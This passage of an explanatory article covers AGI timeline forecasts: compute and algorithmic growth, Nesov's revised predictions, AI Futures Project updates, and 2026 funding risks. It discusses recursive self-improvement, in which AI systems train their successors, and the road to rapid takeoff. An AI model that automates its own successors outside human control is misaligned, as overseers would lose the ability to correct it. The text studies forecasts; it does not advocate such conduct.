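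The second equation has no term for researchers, so algorithms can improve only as fast as experimental compute allows. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without more compute. When they added human researchers, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that check assumes that OpenAI's staff keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year while compute growth slows, and AI systems doing research could multiply much faster than that.

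### Whether better algorithms can make up the difference

If algorithms kept improving at their old pace, slower compute growth would matter much less. With a threefold algorithmic gain every year, effective compute (raw compute multiplied by algorithmic gains) would grow 10.7-fold a year before the slowdown and 4.2-fold a year after it. That is only a 1.6-fold slowdown on the logarithmic measure.

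Nesov thinks such figures exaggerate, because most algorithmic gains don't compound. If a farm grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after, its total fruit harvest hasn't grown a thousandfold. Similarly, a better way to filter text may help the models of its day but not later models that need all the text they can get. Nesov cited a direct comparison of the original 2017 Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an improved version from about six years later. Together, the improvements were worth about a fivefold increase in compute, or 1.3 times a year. At that rate, the slowdown in effective compute is 2.5-fold.

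A critic replied that most improvements carry over to larger models, citing the Transformer and reinforcement learning for reasoning. The critic also offered three other comparisons, one with gains well below three- or fourfold a year and two with gains of about fourfold, and concluded that gains can compound over at least three years. Nesov's comparison leaves out everything after pretraining, as well as mixture-of-experts models, which he acknowledges would raise the total. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate includes later training and comes to 3.5 times a year, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37. It is not yet clear from the evidence whether the slowdown would be mild or severe.

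In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier forecasting model with the one described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model starts from METR's time-horizon trend and adjusts it for both slower growth in compute, staff and other inputs, which flattens the trend, and AI's help with research, which steepens it. The trend may also steepen on its own, since an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite time horizon.

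With Lifland's median settings, the predicted arrival of superhuman coders moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years came from expecting AI to help less before it fully automates coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, and treating experimental compute as an input added about another. The rest came from updated parameters. Lifland had said the slowdown would hardly affect the median, but it did, though by less than the lower estimate of AI's help.

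The model also includes the feedback loop that Whitfill and colleagues exclude. Once AI has automated research, each improvement in its judgement about which experiments to run could make the next improvement come sooner, with no extra compute. In the median case, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of simulations the doublings get faster. A forecast that ties progress to compute would be badly wrong in those cases.

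Kokotajlo and Lifland used their judgement to adjust the results, giving medians of 2030 and mid-2032 for an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. These dates depend heavily on the shape of the time-horizon trend. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing only the parameter that controls whether successive doublings get easier or harder can move automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That range is several times larger than the delays that Whitfill and colleagues attribute to slower compute growth.

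### Soon, or over a long period

In August 2025 Nesov gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2025–2027, 30% in total by about 2030, another 50% in 2030–2045 and 20% later, with a median of about 2034. The table below converts these probabilities into yearly rates, taking 2030 as the start of the slow period and the end of 2034 as the median.

| Period | Probability of AGI | Average per year | Yearly chance if AGI has not yet arrived |
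|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025–2027 | 10% | 4 points | 4% |
| 2028–2029 | 20% | 10 points | 12% |
| 2030–2034 | 20% | 4 points | 7% |
| 2035–2045 | 30% | 2.7 points | 8% |
| After 2045 | 20% | – | – |

In Nesov's forecast, the probability of AGI arriving peaks once, just before compute growth slows, then goes into a long decline. The early 2030s are still likelier than any later period of the same length. People often summarise arguments like his as "AGI soon or much later", which wrongly suggests two peaks with a gap between them. Nesov reasoned that companies would need time to make full use of the compute they already had, and that if AGI still hadn't arrived after that, the same amount of compute was less likely to be enough. A delay in building the five-gigawatt sites would only shift some probability within 2029–2033.

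The last column falls much less than compute growth does. The yearly probability declines partly because AGI may already have arrived. If it hasn't, the chance in each later year stays at around 7–8%, although compute is growing about three times more slowly. If the 30% covers all of 2030 as well, the drop almost disappears. Nesov was evidently counting on more than compute, and he mentions that slower decades would leave time for laborious engineering work. His forecast is therefore less pessimistic about the 2030s than the compute argument alone would be.

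Benjamin Todd, who has written about AGI since 2014, reached a similar conclusion in spring 2025. He expected the growth of both compute and the research workforce to run into limits around 2028–2032. Another tenfold increase in spending would require hundreds of billions of dollars, and AI chips could need 40% of US electricity. Progress would then slow unless AI earned enough to pay for its next generation or contributed enough to research to replace the missing growth. Todd gave roughly even odds on whether progress would slow, though his estimate varied between 30% and 80% from day to day.

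These odds aren't directly comparable with Nesov's 30% by 2030, because Todd cares most about AI that can meaningfully contribute to AI research, which may come well before AGI. Todd also gave more weight to the research workforce. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress needs exponentially more researchers, and talented ones would eventually run out even if money didn't. He estimated that if compute and algorithmic efficiency grew by 50% a year instead of threefold, an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half. That estimate fits combined growth of 50%; if each grew by 50%, the advance would take about seven years. Todd, too, expected a gradual slowdown, and he thought mixed outcomes were possible, such as a war over Taiwan that delayed AGI into the early 2030s.

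## How the forecast changed in 2026

By early 2026 Nesov had dropped one of the two claims supporting his original argument. In a forum comment reviewing what he had learned since mid-2025, he concluded that RLVR is "more than mere elicitation". Researchers had used it to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a model no bigger than DeepSeek-V3, and language models had solved some open technical problems. Nesov now thought RLVR could probably train the deep skills that AGI needs, especially in larger models, although it improves the skills that developers choose to train much more than others.

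Because more useful models would earn more money, Nesov also thought it more likely than before that an AI company would earn $100 billion a year before 2030, enough to pay for a training system of 2–5 gigawatts (GW). He even considered $1 trillion a year plausible before 2030–2032. That would pay for 30–50 GW, but he doubted that suppliers could build such a system before the mid-2030s. His forecast had not previously included manufacturing as a limit that money can't remove.

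Growth in training compute had looked likely to halve after 2026, earlier than first forecast, because nobody seemed to be planning a single 5 GW system for 2028–2029. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, changed this. Nvidia designed it mainly for 8-bit arithmetic, in which it is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell, compared with 1.6 times in 16-bit. One gigawatt of Rubin chips can do about 5.6e21 8-bit FLOP/s, so 2 GW can do 1.1e22, about three-quarters of what the 2025 post had projected for a 5 GW system in 2028. At roughly $40–50 billion per gigawatt, the smaller system costs $80–100 billion instead of $200 billion. It can replace the 5 GW system only if the largest models can train in 8-bit arithmetic without getting worse. Nesov took the fact that Nvidia was willing to give up 16-bit speed as evidence that they can.

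He therefore expected compute to keep growing two- to fourfold a year until 2029, more slowly until 2035, and more slowly still after that. His median for AGI became 2032–2033, slightly earlier than in August 2025. He gave AGI about a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2032, with the first 10% covering both 2026 and 2027. These numbers are consistent if each 10% is the chance that AGI arrives in that period, given that it hasn't arrived before. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2032 is then 53% (0.9^6), so the median falls in 2033. Nesov said his timelines hadn't changed notably overall. The biggest difference is in the early 2030s, when the yearly chance used to be about 7%.

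### From a cliff to a gradual slowdown

In a short post in autumn 2026, Nesov described the slowdown in terms of model size, measured in total parameters. The sizes are his estimates of what companies can run in practice.

| Year | Practical size (parameters) | Time since previous size | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 trillion | – | – |
| 2026 | 20 trillion | 1 year | 10x |
| 2028 | 200 trillion | 2 years | 3.2x |
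| 2032 | 2,000 trillion | 4 years | 1.8x |

Nesov guesses that each tenfold step brings a similar amount of progress, about as much as Anthropic's best models made in the year they went from Sonnet 4.5 through Opus to Fable 5. If so, the pace of progress halves after 2026 and again after 2028, whereas the 2025 calculation had a single 3.7-fold drop.

The jump in 2025–2026 came from an increase in fast memory that companies can't repeat every year. A model runs slowly and expensively unless its parameters fit into the fast memory of a group of closely linked chips. Nvidia's older eight-chip servers had roughly 1 terabyte of this memory, while a 72-chip Blackwell rack has 14–20 terabytes. If parameters take up half the memory at half a byte each, a 20-terabyte rack can hold 20 trillion of them.

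Nesov's forecast for 2028 assumes linked systems with 110 terabytes of memory. In 2026 there were reports that Nvidia would cut the memory of its planned Kyber rack from 147 terabytes to 110, and then that it would delay the rack by a year. Nvidia later confirmed a system of eight smaller racks, which would also reach 110 terabytes if each chip has the rumoured amount of memory. Several of these systems working in sequence would have enough memory for a model with more than 400 trillion parameters, but companies won't have enough compute to train one that large. Nesov's more detailed estimate from mid-2026 was 240 trillion parameters.

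The same estimate has pretraining compute rising from 1.3e27 FLOP in 2026 to 2e28 in 2028 and 2.2e29 in 2031. That is 3.9 times a year at first and 2.2 times a year afterwards:

ln 3.9 / ln 2.2 = 1.36 / 0.79 ≈ 1.7

Compute growth therefore slows by a factor of 1.7. The 2031 figure is hardly higher than the old forecast implied. Under that forecast, compute would have grown 1.4 times a year from 5e28 in 2028 to 1.4e29 in 2031, or almost twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. Nesov had changed his forecast of the path to 2031 much more than his forecast of the level reached by then.

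Nesov still expects training text to run short. At his ratio of 240 tokens per active parameter, the 2028 model would ideally train on about 900 trillion tokens and the 2031 model on about 3,000 trillion, but he assumes only 200 trillion unique tokens. For 2031, he splits the 15-fold shortfall evenly, making the model four times larger than ideal and repeating the text four times. A May 2026 paper supports this rule with experiments of around 1e19 FLOP, ten orders of magnitude smaller than the runs he forecasts. Allowing for the shortage, Nesov expects about two-thirds as much improvement from 2028 to 2031 as from 2026 to 2028. It would also take three years instead of two, so progress per year would be 2.25 times slower.

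Limited factory capacity also slows the buildout gradually. Drawing on SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, Nesov estimates that the world will add about 43 GW of AI datacenters in 2027, 41 in 2028, 47 in 2029 and 49 in 2030. That would be a sharp change from the growth estimated by Epoch AI, which has global AI computing capacity doubling every seven months, so that it grows 3.3-fold a year. The Epoch AI estimate is among the sources for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

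As a simplified example, suppose the world starts from nothing, adds 45 GW every year and scraps chips after five years. Total capacity doubles in the second year, grows by half in the third and by a quarter in the fifth. In the sixth year, the new chips only replace the ones being scrapped, and from then on compute grows only because the new chips are better. If the first year is 2027, the sixth is 2032, which is when Nesov expects the larger slowdown.

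### Slow-learning AGI and the long road to takeoff

In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, which he had posted by late August 2026, Nesov worked out the slow case. He argues that takeoff could come decades after recursive self-improvement (RSI), although people usually expect it to follow quickly. RSI is when AI systems build their own successors with little or no human input. Takeoff is the later stage, when AI improves so fast that it soon far exceeds human ability.

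His reason is that a released model can use whatever is in its prompt, but gains deep new skills only when somebody trains the next version with RLVR. An AI could take over this work by finding its own weaknesses, writing tasks and automatic graders for them, and training its successor. By Nesov's estimate, three months of a 1 GW datacenter costs $3 billion and produces 300 trillion tokens. A task that takes 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens uses about 300,000 tokens, so the datacenter could work through about a billion tasks in that time, far more than people could write by hand.

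Nesov calls this loop "prosaic RSI" and counts it as AGI because it could eventually learn any skill. This is a looser threshold than already being able to do essentially all human cognitive work. Each round would take weeks to months, most of it spent waiting for training to finish. Even an AI that thinks 100 to 1,000 times faster than a person would have to wait. Smaller models train faster but probably aren't capable enough to run the loop.

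More compute would shorten the wait, but the loop closes just as the buildout reaches its limits. Chipmakers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and the supply of these machines and of skilled workers grows slowly. In Nesov's slow case, only robots overcome this:

| Stage | Length | Reached in |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates the building of its successors | – | 2028–2032 |
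| AI makes robots useful for most physical work | 2–3 years | 2030–2034 |
| Industry converts to robot production and matches human industry's capacity to build compute | 3–5 years | 2034–2039 |
| Robots building robots enlarge the compute buildout 1,000-fold | about 10 years | 2044–2050 |

The last stage assumes that robot industry doubles every year, which would multiply it by 1,024 in ten years. If each doubling took two years, the stage would end in 2054–2059. Nesov expects 1,000 times more compute to make each round of training 1,000 times faster, so that research that would have taken centuries takes months. He expects this research to produce the missing invention, a way for AI to learn deep skills quickly while it works. The full speedup requires training to spread efficiently over 1,000 times as many chips, which nobody has tried.

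The twenty years are an upper bound. In the comments, Nesov gave a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032, before any of the robot stages matter much. The missing invention could come at any time, and he thought existing compute was already enough to exploit it. He was much more confident that takeoff would come by 2060 unless a ban, a pause or other disruption prevented it.

One commenter doubted the chip shortage because Nvidia has new designs planned for 2028 and beyond, TSMC will try not to repeat its 2026–2027 shortage of factory space, and Google and Chinese companies make chips too. Nesov answered that he only meant a slowdown compared with 2022–2027. Transistors no longer shrink much, and newer manufacturing processes need more EUV steps for each wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut. The computing power that factories produce each year therefore can't grow much faster than the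 number of EUV machines. This limit applies to other chip designers too, since the most advanced chips all need the same machines, though China could add supply if it learned to build its own.

The same commenter found it implausible that two decades might pass without an important new idea. Nesov replied that in some sense it took more than 60 years to invent the Transformer. The commenter objected that a Transformer would have been useless until computers were fast enough to run one. If new ideas do depend on growth in compute, the enormous buildout before 2032 makes an early breakthrough more likely. If none has come by then, the slower growth afterwards makes a long wait more likely.

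Others thought investors would fund robots before the robots became profitable, as they had done with datacenters. One pointed out that robotics is already a $50 billion industry and that optimists expect $2.5 trillion by 2035. Nesov noted that AI datacenters also existed before ChatGPT, but spending on them reached a trillion dollars a year only some years after it was clear that the product could make money. In his own schedule, robots match the car industry's revenue of $2–3 trillion a year in 2034–2039, which is consistent with the optimists' forecast.

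After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nesov moved his date for the first stage, prosaic RSI, about a year earlier, with prototypes plausible in 2027. Astra seemed to him more convincingly on the edge of being able to learn any engineering skill than Anthropic's Mythos 5 had.

The argument had by now changed in three respects:

| | May 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When compute growth slows | Sharply, after about 2028 | Gradually from 2028, more strongly from 2032 |
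| Why it slows | Spending can't keep multiplying | Factories can't keep multiplying their output |
| What may take decades | AGI | Takeoff |

### The money in late 2026

The shift from money to manufacturing assumes that AI companies can pay for whatever the factories produce. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) that Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier. That is an annual rate of $68 billion. If revenue grew by 47% again in the next quarter, the annual rate would reach $100 billion, the income behind Nesov's 2025 spending ceiling, and Anthropic could pass that level three years before 2030.

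The same results show that Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% and that its operating profit turned into a loss of $567 million, mainly because of expensive short-term compute contracts. Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Nesov's newer forecast can hold even if revenue grows much less than tenfold a year. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to have about 10 GW by the end of 2027, and thinks a leading company could have 40 GW by the end of 2030. At his price of $12 billion per gigawatt a year, 10 GW would cost $120 billion a year and 40 GW would cost $480 billion. To cover the larger sum, Anthropic would need seven times its current revenue, which means multiplying it by about 1.6 each year. This is far slower than its recent growth, though very fast for a company of that size,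 and revenue of $480 billion would leave nothing for salaries or other costs.

Training systems have turned out smaller than the 2025 post projected. Nesov estimates that companies trained the leading models of 2026 with about 300 megawatts and 1.3e27 FLOP, a third of the 4e27 he had expected from that year's largest site. Some of the gap is due to delay, since the second phase of Abilene, which brings the site to 1 GW, was due only during 2026. In 2028, 1 GW of Rubin chips would be enough for a training run of 2e28 FLOP. A company with 10 GW would then use a tenth of its compute to pretrain its largest model, and customers would be paying for much of the rest. The difficulty of raising $140 billion for one training system, which was the obstacle in 2025, matters less when that system is a small part of a fleet that already earns money.

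Funding could still limit the buildout before manufacturing does. In *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026), Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that share prices depend on AI delivering the expected profits. If lenders withdrew, the buildout could slow quickly, because chips make up about 70% of a datacenter's cost and, as Nesov noted in early 2026, companies probably don't have to buy them until the last year before it opens. Leaving a finished site without chips would cut its annual cost from $10–15 billion per gigawatt to about $2 billion. A fall in revenue in 2027 could therefore cause something like the slowdown Nesov first forecast, at nearly the same date.

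### Shorter forecasts from the AI Futures team

The AI 2027 forecasters moved their dates earlier over the course of the year. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed these dates only slightly but added two new ways of estimating them. The team's favourite starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put it at 2 in August 2026, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19:

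log₂ 19 × 5 months ≈ 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. The second new method extrapolates the leading company's revenue. It gave a similar date, as did the older method based on time horizons. Kokotajlo found the agreement striking, but the three methods all depend on guesses by the same few people, and AI Futures Project acknowledged that its authors might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They assumed that revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year. Anthropic's 47% a quarter, if it continued, would be 4.7-fold.

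The November update changed the forecast much more. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Three months before the update, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. Unless someone deliberately slows development, all the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

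METR's estimate was the biggest reason for the change, but it is imprecise. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup between 1.3x and 3x. The case for 2027 doesn't depend entirely on this estimate, because extrapolating Anthropic's own figures on the share of its research that AI has automated also gives late 2027. Extrapolating what its staff say about uplift gives mid-2028.

If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI will have taken over AI research several years before Nesov's larger slowdown. Nesov would still expect such an AI to spend most of its time waiting for training runs. The AI Futures team moved some way towards this view in August, when it changed its model to include the training needed to turn better software into a better AI. The change lowered the model's estimate of how likely very fast takeoffs are. A 1.7-fold speedup is consistent with both positions, because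 training runs could allow that much acceleration and still prevent a tenfold one.
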